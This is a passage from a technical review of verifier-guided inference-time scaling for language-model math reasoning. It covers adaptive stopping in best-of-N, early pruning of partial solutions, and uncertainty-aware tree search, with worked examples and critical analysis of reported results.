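| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | OlympiadBench | 16.7% | 16.7% | 18.0% | 2 of 150 | 19% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | MathVerse | 45.7% | 44.3% | 46.4% | 26 of 3,940 | 33% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | MathVista | 63.3% | 62.8% | 64.0% | 7 of 1,000 | 27% |

The token savings are substantial everywhere, but the gains in accuracy are small. On MathVision and OlympiadBench, the gains are two to six problems, which could easily be chance. For example, if ACA corrected 12 wrong answers on MathVision but changed 8 correct answers to wrong ones, the net gain would be four, and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about half the time.

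The baseline also varies. In a separate experiment with the same two verifiers, best-of-16 scored up to 0.7 points higher or lower than in this table. Against those scores, ACA's gain on MathVerse with the Qwen-based verifier would be 16 problems instead of 26. But all eight gains remain positive, so the tests are good evidence that ACA saves tokens without losing accuracy.

The token counts include the generator's output but not the verifier's computation. ACA can need up to four rounds of generation, and *On the Overscaling Curse of Parallel Thinking* (2026) reports substantial delays from other methods that adapt the number of samples during generation.

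### Why extra candidates can hurt

Without early stopping, ACA always produces 16 solutions. It still used 6% to 18% fewer tokens by reusing prefixes, but accuracy fell in six of the eight comparisons and was unchanged in the other two. The drops on MathVerse were 58 and 55 problems.

Li and colleagues suggest that the additional candidates may lead an imperfect PRM to score a wrong solution highest. Suppose the leader after four solutions is correct, and each new solution has a 3% chance of being wrong but scoring higher. Over twelve more solutions, the chance that at least one displaces the leader is 31%. More solutions can help only if the leader is wrong, so stopping when there is a clear leader avoids this risk in the cases where they are least likely to help.

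This can't be the whole explanation, because fixed best-of-16 has just as many candidates and was more accurate. Another likely reason is that ACA's candidates are less varied. Up to 12 of the 16 come from prefixes of earlier solutions, and if a prefix contains an error the verifier missed, its continuations usually keep the error and may all score well. Li and colleagues didn't test early stopping with fresh solutions in place of reworked ones, so it's possible that stopping produces the whole gain in accuracy and that reworking only saves tokens.

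### How much the learned uncertainty adds

Li and colleagues also ran ACA with a standard PRM in two versions. One used √(μ(1 − μ)) as a proxy for σ. The other used no uncertainty, so it stopped when the leader's score was far enough ahead and reworked the lowest-scoring step. The table gives the average accuracy over the four benchmarks and the saving in total tokens.

| Verifier and procedure | Accuracy, InternVL2.5-8B | Tokens saved | Accuracy, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Tokens saved |
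|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PRM, best-of-16 | 33.3% | 0% | 35.2% | 0% |
| Standard PRM, ACA with no uncertainty | 34.5% | 40% | 35.2% | 49% |
| Standard PRM, ACA with the proxy | 35.5% | 18% | 36.9% | 24% |
| BetaPRM, best-of-16 | 36.7% | 0% | 37.8% | 0% |
| BetaPRM, ACA with learned uncertainty | 37.6% | 32% | 38.8% | 31% |

ACA with BetaPRM was the most accurate, but BetaPRM also led in fixed best-of-16. Compared with best-of-16 using the same verifier, ACA added about one point with the learned uncertainty and about two with the proxy. Part of the proxy's gain may come from its selection rule, which penalizes uncertain steps, unlike the standard PRM's best-of-16.

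The learned uncertainty has a clearer advantage in token use, with fewer tokens than the proxy in seven of the eight comparisons. The proxy is larger than σ for any given score, so its bounds are wider and ACA stops early less often. The version with no uncertainty saved the most tokens and on average did at least as well as the standard PRM's own best-of-16. A simple margin between scores may therefore be enough when saving tokens matters most.

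### Weaknesses of the stopping test

The uncertainty penalty enters the calculation twice, once in the score and once in the bounds. With c = 0.3, the two bounds simplify to:

leader's lower bound = average μ − 0.8U

rival's upper bound = average μ − 0.2U

A rival's upper bound therefore falls as its uncertainty rises, although an upper bound should rise with uncertainty. It does so only if c is greater than 0.5. The rival with a score of 0.62 and an uncertainty of 0.06 has an average μ of 0.65. If its uncertainty rises to 0.15 and its average μ stays the same, its upper bound falls from 0.638 to 0.62, and ACA becomes more likely to stop. When ACA chooses between two rivals with the same average μ, it also reworks the one whose score is more certain.

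The bounds also have no stated error rate. Suppose each solution's true quality is normally distributed around its score with standard deviation U, independently of the others. If the leader and one rival are equally uncertain and the leader only just passes the test, the chance that the rival is better is 34% at c = 0.3 and 8% at c = 1. Real errors are probably not independent, because the same verifier scored both solutions.

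Passing the test shows only that the leader is ahead of its rivals. With c = 0.3 and an uncertainty of 0.05 for every candidate, a leader at 0.35 passes against rivals at 0.20, even though BetaPRM's scores imply that all of them, including the leader, will probably fail. The threshold rules for best-of-N would usually keep sampling here if such problems sometimes produced high scores.

ACA can apply its test after 4, 8 and 12 solutions, and each test is another chance to stop by mistake. If a wrong leader had an independent 10% chance of passing each test, it would pass at least once in 27% of runs. The real increase is smaller because successive tests share many of the same solutions. *When Should an AI Workflow Release?* (Cho and Sun, 2026) proves a general lower bound on the risk from repeated testing. If each test has at least a probability q of a false pass, whatever the earlier results,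 then the probability of at least one false pass in T tests is at least 1 − e^(−qT). For q = 0.05 and ten tests, that bound is 39%.

Finally, ACA can fail to stop when two correct solutions have similar scores. If two solutions to the cookie problem both reach 6 and score 0.78 and 0.77, neither is clearly ahead, so ACA continues. It may then cut and rework a correct solution, even though the matching answers are evidence for stopping.

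### Sequential tests with an error guarantee

*Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment* (Singh and Chowdhury, 2026) addresses the last two problems with a method called e-RWSC. The method groups solutions by final answer, so agreement among them counts in favor of stopping, and its error guarantee holds no matter how often the program checks whether to stop.

The test works like a series of bets. Each distinct answer gets an account that starts at 1 when the answer first appears. Before each new solution, the program bets part of the account that the solution will give the same answer. With a typical bet, agreement multiplies the account by 1.6 and disagreement by 0.4. If the generator gives that answer at most half the time, the account doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20.

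The program stops when the account for the first answer to appear reaches 20, the second 60, or the third 120, with higher limits for later answers. These limits keep the total error rate below 10%, because the chances 1/20 + 1/60 + 1/120 + … add up to 10%. If every solution to the cookie problem gives the answer 6 and every bet is of this size, the account passes 20 after seven agreements, so the program stops at the eighth solution.

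The verifier's scores affect only the size of the bets and the choice of solution to return from the winning group, so a bad verifier can slow the test but can't invalidate it. The test guarantees that the answer makes up more than half of the generator's output, not that it is correct. If most of the generator's solutions use one dozen as the batch size, the test will certify the answer 3.

On MATH500 with Qwen2.5-3B and a limit of 512 solutions, e-RWSC certified an answer for 65.2% of problems, and 94.5% of those answers were correct. Its overall accuracy was 78.0% with 196 solutions on average, compared with 69.8% for best-of-512. The measured rate of false certification was at most 0.4%, far below the permitted rate, so the test is conservative and probably generates more solutions than it needs to. With a limit of 24 solutions, a simpler agreement test called ConSol was slightly more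 accurate than e-RWSC, at 75.4% against 74.4%, and used 8.0 solutions instead of 15.6. ConSol needs no verifier, but it has no valid error guarantee.

Cho and Sun test the verifier's scores directly. They collect incorrect outputs that scored well and compare each new output's score with theirs. A score that few of the incorrect outputs reached counts as evidence that the generator can solve the task. The evidence accumulates as in the betting test, and the program releases its current output once the total reaches 10, for an error rate of 10%.

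The experiment used Python tasks, where the generator wrote ten programs in sequence and 30 visible tests served as the verifier. For 30 tasks, the generator never produced a correct program, and the method released none. A rule that stopped when the score was high and stable released a wrong program in 7 of those 30. On the 148 solvable tasks, the new method released a program 77% of the time, and all of those programs were correct. However, zero errors in 30 tasks is compatible with a true error rate of nearly 10%. The verifier was also a set of tests, not a learned model.

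One of the examples shows how the guarantee can fail. Wrong programs for one task scored 0.967 ten times in a row, and each score multiplied the evidence by 1.185. The evidence had reached 5.5 by the tenth program, so the method correctly released nothing, but four more programs with the same score would have taken it past 10. The guarantee assumes that on an unsolvable task the next score is no more likely to be high than a random draw from the pool, whatever the earlier scores were. A verifier that makes the same mistake on every similar candidate breaks this assumption.

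Reworking adds a further complication because the generator's later candidates depend on the verifier's earlier scores. *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops* (Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut, 2026) presents a method that allows any such dependence within a run and still bounds the expected share of wrong outputs among those accepted. The method needs correctness labels from complete past runs that resemble the new one. The paper tests it on protein design, not reasoning.

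### Abandoning a solution midway

ACA generates every solution to the end before judging it. *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection* (2024) is an early example of scoring unfinished solutions instead. It drops those whose partial scores suggest they are unlikely to be the best.

Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, add a guarantee on how often this discards a solution that would have succeeded. After each step, a small classifier estimates the probability g that the solution will succeed, based on all the verifier's scores so far. With π as the overall success rate, the evidence of failure is:

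evidence = (1 − g)/g × π/(1 − π)

If 57% of solutions succeed overall and g has fallen to 0.20, the evidence is 4 × 1.33 = 5.3. To set the cutoff, the researchers record the highest evidence that each known successful solution reached at any step. For a false-alarm rate of 10%, they choose a cutoff that fewer than 10% of successful solutions should exceed, with a margin for the limited sample. Because the cutoff is based on the maximum over all steps, it already accounts for checking the evidence repeatedly. The method needs at least 49 successful solutions, and a few hundred solutions in total worked well in their tests.

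The method kept false alarms below the chosen rate on all six datasets, which included mathematics and question answering, but the savings were modest. On MATH it used 84% of the original tokens, and accuracy fell from 57% to 49%. The model generated only one solution per problem, so abandoning a good one lost the answer. In best-of-N, another solution might replace it. The guarantee also holds only on average over successful solutions, so correct solutions with unusual steps may trigger many more false alarms than ordinary ones.

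*Cut Your Losses! Learning to Prune Paths Early for Efficient Parallel Reasoning* (Bi, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives the broadest evidence that abandoning solutions can work. Its method, STOP, generates 64 prefixes of 2,048 tokens and finishes only the eight most promising. A small module, trained on labels from Monte Carlo continuations, scores each prefix from the generator's internal state. STOP doesn't estimate the uncertainty of its scores and has no error guarantee.

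They tested STOP with four generators of 1.5 to 20 billion parameters on five benchmarks. In all 20 combinations, the eight finished solutions were correct more often on average than the full 64, by 2 to 15 percentage points. On AIME 2024 with the smallest generator, the share of correct solutions rose from 30.1% to 37.9%, and STOP used 74% fewer tokens than finishing all 64. Generating only eight solutions would have used about half as many tokens as STOP, so the benefit is better solutions rather than the lowest token use. With the same compute budget as ordinary sampling, STOP raised the accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B on AIME 2025 from 84% to nearly 90%.

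Separate verifier models did much worse at the same task. They improved the average in only 8 of 16 combinations, so their scores for the first 2,048 tokens were barely better than chance at identifying weak solutions. That prefix may be too short for them, since the reasoning models in these tests often write more than 10,000 tokens per solution.

A search can abandon a candidate partway through a step. *Accelerating LLM Reasoning via Early Rejection with Partial Reward Modeling* (Cheshmi, Khan and colleagues, 2025) applies a PRM to unfinished steps during beam search and reports 1.4 to 9 times less computation with no loss of accuracy. It also bounds the chance of dropping the best candidate by (N − 1) × exp(−Δ²/4s²), where Δ is the smallest expected gap between the best candidate's partial score and any other candidate's, and s is the noise. With 16 candidates, the bound is 3% if the gap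 is five times the noise, but it is useless if the gap is only twice the noise. "Best" here means the candidate the PRM would eventually score highest, which may still be wrong.

ACA restarts from a rival of the leader, but a program can also use the freed capacity to restart from the strongest prefixes. Gambit, the method in *Thought-Level Beam Search for Reasoning* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2026), periodically replaces the lowest-scoring solutions with new branches of the highest-scoring ones. On one hard AIME problem, 87.5% of continuations from the top-ranked prefix were correct, compared with 6.2% of independent solutions. Across AIME 2025, Gambit scored 3.3 points higher than abandoning solutions without replacing them, a difference of about one problem in thirty. Yang and colleagues warn that committing too heavily to a single prefix can produce confident but incorrect solutions,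 so they spread the new branches over several prefixes.

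## Which partial solution to extend

A program that builds solutions step by step has to decide after every step which partial solutions to extend and which to drop. If it has only a score for each one, it extends those with the highest scores. If it also has an estimate of each score's uncertainty, it can favor partial solutions with uncertain scores, avoid them, or choose partly at random.

### Four rules applied to one pair of steps

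Two steps that Song and colleagues recorded in a beam search on MATH show how much the choice of rule matters. The wrong step scored 0.85 with a variance of 0.032, and the correct step scored 0.76 with a variance of 0.001. The table uses these scores as means.

| Rule | Wrong step | Correct step | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest mean | 0.85 | 0.76 | Wrong step |
| Upper confidence bound (mean plus one standard deviation) | 1.03 | 0.79 | Wrong step |
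| Lower confidence bound (mean minus one standard deviation) | 0.67 | 0.73 | Correct step |
| Thompson sampling | random draw around 0.85 | random draw around 0.76 | Wrong step 69% of the time |

Thompson sampling draws one random value for each step and extends the step with the higher draw. If the draws are Normal, their difference has a mean of 0.09 and a standard deviation of √(0.032 + 0.001) = 0.18, so Thompson sampling picks the wrong step 69% of the time. Normal draws can exceed 1, which is impossible for a success probability. If the draws instead come from Beta distributions with the same means and variances, it picks the wrong step about 76% of the time.

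Using the lower bound, the program chooses the correct step only if it subtracts more than 0.61 standard deviations. Li and colleagues subtract half a standard deviation when they score solutions with BetaPRM, which would leave the wrong step ahead here by 0.76 to 0.74.

One pair isn't enough to establish which rule is best, and Song and colleagues chose this one to illustrate an overrated step. In their other example, a correct step with unconventional wording was underrated. Suppose such a step has a mean of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.20, and a wrong but conventional step has a mean of 0.65 and a standard deviation of 0.03. The lower-bound rule now selects the wrong step (0.62 to 0.35), while the upper-bound rule selects the correct one (0.75 to 0.68). Thompson sampling selects the correct step 31% of the time.

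### When optimism pays

Upper bounds and Thompson sampling come from the study of bandit problems, in which a player chooses repeatedly among options with unknown rewards, like a gambler facing a row of slot machines. *Scalable Exploration via Ensemble++* (2024) describes Thompson sampling as a loop in which the player draws one plausible version of the rewards, chooses the option that looks best under it, observes the actual reward, and updates the estimates. Optimism does little lasting harm in this setting, because an overrated option gives a poor reward when the player tries it, and its estimate falls.

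A verifier-guided search usually has no reward to observe. Extending a prefix just produces more text for the same verifier to score. The later scores can still be informative. If the unusual opening of the cookie problem leads to "4 × 1.5 = 6 cookies per person", the new step is ordinary arithmetic that the verifier probably scores well. But later steps can also hide an error. After "8 × 10 = 80 cookies", the next step might be "80 ÷ 16 = 5", a correct calculation from a wrong number. A PRM that judges each step separately may give that step a high score.

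The two cookie openings that score 0.60 show how much the value of exploring depends on those later scores. The familiar opening's success probability is close to 0.60, while the unusual one's is equally likely to be 0.95 or 0.25. Suppose the program extends the unusual opening by a few steps, continues with it if the new score is high, and otherwise returns to the familiar one. The table assumes that high and low scores are equally common.

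| How often the new score is right about the unusual opening | Overall chance of success |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.775 |
| 70% | 0.67 |
| 50% | 0.60 |
| 30% | 0.53 |

If the new score is always right, the program gets 0.95 half the time and 0.60 the other half. If the score is right only half the time, exploring gains nothing. In the last row, the verifier tends to give the bad version of the opening a higher score than the good one, so exploring does worse than extending the familiar opening at once.

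These figures also assume that the program can return to the familiar opening after trying the unusual one. If it drops the familiar opening instead, its chance of success stays at 0.60 even when the new score is perfectly informative, because it can't switch back if that score is low. Monte Carlo tree search can switch back, but beam search has to keep both openings to benefit from the trial.

Optimism is easier to justify when a program can reliably check finished solutions, for example by running a complete set of tests on code or a proof checker on a proof. Checking a finished solution then provides the reward that the bandit methods require. A sound prefix can still lead to a wrong completion, so one failure is only weak evidence against the prefix.

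### Keeping a prefix and choosing an answer

Beam search can't recover a prefix it has dropped, while keeping a bad one wastes only the computation spent on it. This favors keeping some doubtful prefixes, especially if they would fail for different reasons from the leading ones. Suppose two prefixes each have a 0.75 probability of success but share most of their steps, so they succeed or fail together. A third takes a different route and has a 0.60 probability of success, independent of the other two. If the beam has room for two, keeping the similar pair gives a 75% chance that at least one succeeds, while keeping one of them and the third gives 1 − 0.25 × 0.40, or 90%.

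The doubtful prefix is valuable here because its errors differ from those of the other prefixes. Its uncertain score is only a rough sign of that difference, since an unusual route is more likely to be unlike the verifier's training data. The sign can mislead when several doubtful prefixes share the same unusual mistake.

Choosing the final answer differs from choosing which partial solution to extend because it yields no information for later choices. If each answer's mean score were an unbiased estimate of correctness given all the information available to the verifier, the best choice would be the answer with the highest mean, whatever its uncertainty. Penalizing uncertain scores helps because the highest of many noisy scores tends to be too high, and the noisiest scores can be wrong by the most.

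A standard correction moves each score towards the average for similar solutions:

corrected score = average + (score − average) × V / (V + variance of the score)

V is the variance of true quality across solutions. Suppose true quality averages 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.15. If the scores of 0.85 and 0.76 from the recorded beam search are noisy measurements with the reported variances, the estimates of true quality become 0.70 and 0.75, so the correct step, which had the lower score, now ranks first.

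Unlike a lower bound, this correction raises uncertain scores that are below average. A score of 0.45 with a variance of 0.032 would become 0.54, while subtracting one standard deviation would reduce it to 0.27. A lower bound is therefore a reasonable approximation when choosing among high-scoring finished solutions, but it penalizes low-scoring prefixes too heavily when they may still be worth exploring. The correction removes only random error. If the verifier consistently scores one kind of mistake too high, with a small variance, the correction hardly changes the score.

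A program can also reduce its dependence on one score by combining several solutions. In *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained a value model with 1.5 billion parameters on 2.5 million reasoning traces. They used it to choose among blocks of text, so they didn't have to divide long reasoning into steps, and then took a weighted vote over the finished answers. With DeepSeek reasoning models, this did better than majority voting and best-of-N. The search had no separate uncertainty estimate, so a search can do well without one if the value model is good enough.

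### Group Thompson Sampling

In their study of search failures, Yu and colleagues found that imperfect verifiers misrank candidates and sometimes drop every valid path. Group Thompson Sampling is a response to that problem. Yu, Li and Wang (2025) designed it for their value model with an ensemble in the last layer. The method works as follows:

1. The generator writes eight candidate next steps for each prefix in the beam.
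2. The value model processes each resulting prefix once.
3. The program draws a random value for every candidate from the value model's distribution.
4. It keeps the candidate with the highest draw.
5. It repeats the draw and the choice until the beam is full, then extends the prefixes it has kept.

Suppose there are three candidates and room for two. Candidate A has a mean of 0.78 and a standard deviation of 0.03. B and C both have a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.18. The first draws might be 0.79 for A, 0.91 for B and 0.62 for C, so the program keeps B. The next draws might be 0.77 for A and 0.70 for C, so it also keeps A.

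Ordinary value-guided search always keeps A in this example. Ranking by upper bound always drops A, because its upper bound is 0.81 and those of B and C are both 0.93. If no candidate can take both places, Thompson sampling keeps A about 70% of the time and gives the other place to one of the uncertain candidates.

Yu and colleagues tried ranking candidates by upper bound, which did worse than ordinary value-guided search. The missing reward probably explains why. In a bandit problem, an option's bonus shrinks as the player tries it, so a bad option loses its advantage. In a search, each new prefix gets a new bonus, so an unfamiliar wrong argument can keep receiving one at every step. Thompson sampling gives uncertain candidates no fixed bonus, because their draws are as likely to fall below the mean as above it.

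Thompson sampling can still rarely select a sound prefix when there are many doubtful ones. If A competed with eight candidates like B and C, it would have the highest draw less than 2% of the time, because at least one of eight widely spread draws is almost always high. Each retained prefix produces eight candidates, so this could easily happen on an unfamiliar problem.

Yu and colleagues measured the method's coverage on GSM8K, the grade-school problems from Cobbe and colleagues.

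| Method | Coverage with 16 samples |
|---|---|
| Ordinary value-guided search | 85.8% |
| Group Thompson Sampling | 90.5% |
| Repeated sampling without search | 90.8% |

Of the 1,319 problems in the GSM8K test set, Group Thompson Sampling solved about 62 more than ordinary search and about four fewer than repeated sampling. It reduced ordinary search's failures by a third, but this only brought search roughly level with repeated sampling, which needs no value model to produce its 16 solutions.

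Verifier-guided search has an advantage over repeated sampling when the number of samples is small. But if a program can generate 16 samples on problems like these and the goal is coverage, the results give no reason to search. They also don't show which method would return the most correct answers, because the program still has to choose one of the 16 solutions. Search might make that choice easier by producing fewer wrong solutions, but it might also produce wrong solutions that the value model overrates.

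Part of the recovery may come from randomness alone. As the spreads grow, Thompson sampling becomes a random choice among the candidates, and a search that chooses at random behaves much like repeated sampling. Adding enough noise of any kind should therefore bring coverage close to that of repeated sampling. Comparing the method with a search that adds the same amount of noise to every candidate would show how much the learned differences in uncertainty contribute.

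Random draws can select a good prefix despite its low mean score, but they can't identify it as good if the mean scores are almost uninformative. This may be why uncertainty helped so little on MATH.

### Storing a distribution in the tree

PlanU, another tree search for language models, stores a distribution of values at each prefix instead of an average, so it can distinguish between prefixes with the same average. For example, four continuations of one prefix might have values of 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9, while four continuations of another all have values of 0.5. Both averages are 0.5, but only the first prefix has a branch that is likely to succeed.

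A program can use a high quantile of the stored distribution to decide where to explore and the mean to choose an answer. As with the histograms of Sun and colleagues, the spread may be wide because the generator could take either a good step or a bad one, in which case the program should search for the good branch. But it may also be wide because the verifier scores similar text inconsistently, and then there may be no good branch to find.

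### Dropout tree search

Dropout tree search, which Song and colleagues call UATS, uses uncertainty mainly to decide which scores to check again. *Challenges in Inference-Time Scaling with Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search* uses the same acronym for a different method, which trains a second model to predict the PRM's errors. The paper reports a negative result for this method.

The version with fixed settings works as follows:

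1. The program runs the PRM seven times on each prefix with dropout and calculates the mean and variance of the scores.
2. It separates the prefixes into familiar ones, with low variance, and doubtful ones, with high variance.
3. It adds a bonus to each doubtful prefix's mean. If the result is no more than 0.04 below the highest familiar mean, the prefix qualifies for re-scoring.
4. It divides a budget of extra PRM passes among the qualifying prefixes, with more for those that score higher, and updates their means.
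5. It divides the next continuations among all the prefixes, again with more for those that have higher means.

The bonus at step t of a solution is 0.3 × √(2 ln t / K), where K is the number of PRM passes. With seven passes, the bonus is 0.13 at the second step and 0.20 at the fifth. A doubtful prefix therefore qualifies if its mean is within 0.17 of the best familiar prefix at the second step, or within 0.24 at the fifth.

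Song and colleagues set the threshold between familiar and doubtful prefixes at a standard deviation of 0.003, but the value makes more sense as a variance. In their own example, the correct step has a standard deviation of 0.03, ten times the threshold, so it would count as doubtful. Its variance of 0.001 is below the threshold, and the wrong step's variance of 0.032 is well above it.

The formula for sharing out continuations comes from an earlier method called REBASE:

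share of prefix i = exp(mean of i / 0.2) / sum of exp(mean / 0.2) over all prefixes

The program multiplies each share by the total number of continuations and rounds the result. In the recorded pair, the wrong step has a mean of 0.85 and qualifies for re-scoring. If re-scoring doesn't change that mean, the wrong step's share is 61% and the correct step's is 39%, so with eight continuations in total, the wrong step gets five and the correct one gets three.

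A beam search that kept only one prefix would have dropped the correct step. Dropout tree search keeps it but still spends more on the wrong step. Song and colleagues describe high variance as a reason to lower a step's priority, but neither allocation formula includes the variance, which only determines which prefixes may receive extra PRM passes.

Those extra passes have a limited effect. If the 0.85 is the mean of seven passes with a standard deviation of 0.18, its standard error is 0.07. Another 20 passes would reduce the standard error to 0.03. But the average over all dropout patterns has only about a one-in-ten chance of being below the correct step's 0.76. Re-scoring corrects errors caused by an unlucky sample of dropout patterns, but not an error that most of the patterns share.

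The same limit applies to underrated steps. If a correct but unconventional step has a mean of 0.55 and the other step has a mean of 0.76, the unconventional step receives two of the eight continuations. It stays in the search because the allocation is proportional, whether or not the program flags its score as uncertain. With many candidates, its share might round to zero unless re-scoring raises its mean.

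### A learned controller

Fixed settings apply the same thresholds and budgets to easy and difficult steps. Song and colleagues therefore also trained a small neural network, the controller, to adjust these settings during the search. At each step it receives the mean, maximum and variance of the PRM scores, the mean and maximum uncertainty, the depth of the search and the remaining budget. It outputs six settings: the budgets for re-scoring and for continuations, the two thresholds, and the two temperatures that control how strongly each budget is concentrated on high-scoring prefixes.

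The controller first learned to imitate the fixed settings. It then trained for 500 rounds of reinforcement learning on the MATH training problems. In each round it guided ten solutions to one problem, and an algorithm called REINFORCE made decisions more likely if they led to above-average rewards. The reward was:

reward = 1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0, minus 0.05 × share of the budget used

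A correct answer earns 0.975 if it uses half the budget and 0.95 if it uses all of it. Using the second half is therefore worthwhile if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 2.5 percentage points, so the controller has only a weak incentive to save computation.

### The regret theorems

Song and colleagues support their method with two propositions about regret, the loss in success probability from choosing a prefix other than the best one. Both assume that a solution has T steps and that, with probability ε at each step, the candidates include one unlike the PRM's training data.

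The proposition about ordinary search assumes that when an unfamiliar candidate is present, the program chooses wrongly with a probability of at least ρ, and that each wrong choice lowers the success probability by at least Δ. It follows that

expected accuracy ≤ initial success probability − T × ε × ρ × Δ

With an initial success probability of 0.80, ten steps, ε = 0.2, ρ = 0.5 and Δ = 0.1, accuracy is at most 0.70. The loss grows in proportion to the number of steps only because the assumptions fix the loss from each mistake. With 100 steps, the bound would be −0.20, but accuracy can't be negative. The assumptions can't all hold for long solutions, because a prefix with a success probability of 0.05 can't lose 0.1.

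The proposition about uncertainty-aware search averages the scores of Kₜ sampled versions of the PRM at step t and chooses the prefix with the highest value of

average score + √(2 ln t / Kₜ)

If Kₜ grows at least in proportion to t, the bound on the total loss grows roughly as √(T ln T), which is slower than T. Song and colleagues attribute the improvement to accounting for uncertainty and to the exploration bonus.

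However, the bonus is the same for every candidate at a given step, so the rule always chooses the candidate with the highest average. For example, if two candidates average 0.85 and 0.76, a bonus of 0.13 raises their scores to 0.98 and 0.89 without changing their order. The proof also holds without the bonus, because it requires only that every average be close to the true success probability.

The bonus doesn't help distinguish between prefixes in the practical method either. Every prefix has had seven passes when the program decides which ones to re-score, so they all get the same bonus, which only loosens the cutoff. The bonus also cancels out of the formula that allocates the extra passes. A bonus based on each candidate's own standard deviation could change the order, but in the recorded pair it would favor the wrong step even more.

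The improvement comes from two other assumptions. First, the number of samples grows as the solution gets longer, which makes the averages more precise. Second, the average over sampled versions of the PRM equals the true success probability, which rules out the systematic errors that matter most. If a wrong prefix has a true success probability of 0.10 but the sampled versions average 0.85, more samples make the program more likely to choose it. The loss can then grow with every such step, as in ordinary search.

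The bound is also too loose to predict accuracy at realistic lengths. With ten steps, ε = 0.2, and one sample at the first step, two at the second, and so on, the main term of the permitted loss is 2.8, although a success probability can't fall by more than 1. Reducing that term to 0.10 would take about 770 times as many samples, or 7,700 PRM passes for every candidate at the tenth step. Dropout tree search starts with seven passes at every step, so the slower growth in the theorem doesn't apply to it.

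### Results on MATH-500 and AIME

The experiments support dropout tree search better than the theorems do. Song and colleagues tested all fifteen combinations of five generators, from 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, and three PRMs at seven budgets, from 4 to 256 candidate solutions. To compare methods fairly, they let the other methods generate more candidates, using as much extra computation as the dropout passes require.

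The table averages the reported accuracies for the fifteen combinations. DVTS divides the search into separate subtrees, and DORA spreads the budget over distinct lines of reasoning so similar prefixes don't use it up.

| Method | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 64.1% | 10.6% |
| Beam search | 64.6% | 10.6% |
| REBASE | 65.7% | 12.2% |
| DVTS | 66.5% | 12.3% |
| DORA | 68.8% | 13.6% |
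| Dropout tree search, fixed settings | 70.6% | 15.9% |
| Dropout tree search, learned controller | 72.4% | 17.4% |

The paper gives the controller's average on MATH-500 as 73.7%, but its fifteen individual results average 72.4%. The controller's lead over DORA is therefore 3.6 points, not the stated 4.9. The other averages match the individual results.

The controller version had the highest accuracy in every combination on both benchmarks. The version with fixed settings also beat all the earlier methods in nearly every case, although DORA was 0.7 points ahead of it on MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the controller's average lead over DORA there is about one problem. All fifteen combinations use the same 30 problems, so their agreement is weaker evidence than fifteen independent tests would be.

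The results with the Math-Shepherd PRM show that dropping prefixes based on weak scores is risky. For three of the five generators, best-of-N was more accurate on MATH-500 than any of the earlier step-by-step searches. With fixed settings, dropout tree search, which also works step by step, beat best-of-N by 1.6 to 2.7 points in those three cases.

The controller also worked with a PRM it had not been trained with. With Skywork-PRM-1.5B, it improved on the fixed settings by an average of 1.5 points on MATH-500, compared with 2.0 points for the two PRMs used in training. The size of the controller's network had a modest effect, with scores ranging from 84.7% to 86.5% across six sizes in a test with Qwen2.5-7B and the Math-Shepherd PRM. Song and colleagues compared these sizes on MATH-500 itself and used the best one for their main results, so the controller's reported advantage on that benchmark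 may be slightly too large.

To isolate the effect of uncertainty, Song and colleagues removed dropout and used a single PRM score for each prefix. The table shows the results for the version with fixed settings.

| Generator and PRM | MATH-500 without uncertainty | MATH-500 with uncertainty | AIME without uncertainty | AIME with uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 85.6% | 87.7% | 18.8% | 26.2% |
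| Qwen2.5-7B, Math-Shepherd | 80.4% | 84.7% | 21.5% | 24.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Math-Shepherd | 57.7% | 64.5% | 16.0% | 19.6% |

The gains on MATH-500 range from 2.1 to 6.8 points and are larger with the weaker PRM. When Song and colleagues withheld the uncertainty from the controller version, it lost accuracy in all three combinations, by 3.3 to 5.6 points on MATH-500.

This is good evidence that the dropout passes improve the search. The passes measure variance, but they also replace a single score with an average that may rank prefixes better. The allocation formulas use the averages directly and the variance only as a threshold, so averaging could account for much of the gain. Testing a version that spreads the same number of passes evenly over all prefixes, with no threshold, would show whether identifying the uncertain scores also helps.

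## How many continuations to generate

Group Thompson Sampling and dropout tree search divide a fixed number of continuations among prefixes. The number of continuations can also vary, because one prefix may need two and another fifty. Park and colleagues' instance-adaptive scaling calculates it from the PRM's corrected score. Uncertainty-Aware Allocation instead uses how much the generator's candidate steps differ. Both methods set the number before generating the continuations, whereas the stopping rules for best-of-N depend on the scores of responses already generated.

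### From a success probability to a sample size

Suppose each continuation of a prefix is correct with probability p, independently of the others. All N continuations then fail with probability (1 − p)^N. To get at least one correct continuation with probability C, a program needs

(1 − p)^N ≤ 1 − C

Taking logarithms and dividing by log(1 − p), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

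N ≥ log(1 − C) / log(1 − p)

The program rounds N up to a whole number. For a target of C = 0.99, a prefix with p = 0.5 needs 7 continuations and one with p = 0.1 needs 44. When p is small, N is roughly 4.6/p, so halving p doubles N. Raising C from 0.90 to 0.99 also doubles N.

If the verifier's score is 0.5 but the true success probability is 0.1, the program generates 7 continuations, and at least one is correct only about 52% of the time. If the score is 0.1 but the true probability is 0.5, the program generates 37 more continuations than it needs but loses no answers. The first error is more harmful, and it is also more common because PRM scores are usually too high.

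Even an unbiased estimate of p can lead to too few continuations when the true value is lower than the estimate. Both cookie openings have a mean of 0.60, so we would generate six continuations for each. Six are enough for the familiar opening, whose success probability is either 0.55 or 0.65. But if the unusual opening's true value is 0.25, six continuations include a correct one only 82% of the time.

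Park and colleagues therefore use a low quantile of p, normally the 10% output of their corrected PRM. With exact quantiles, the familiar opening still gets six continuations (p = 0.55). The unusual opening gets 17 (p = 0.25) because its score is more uncertain.

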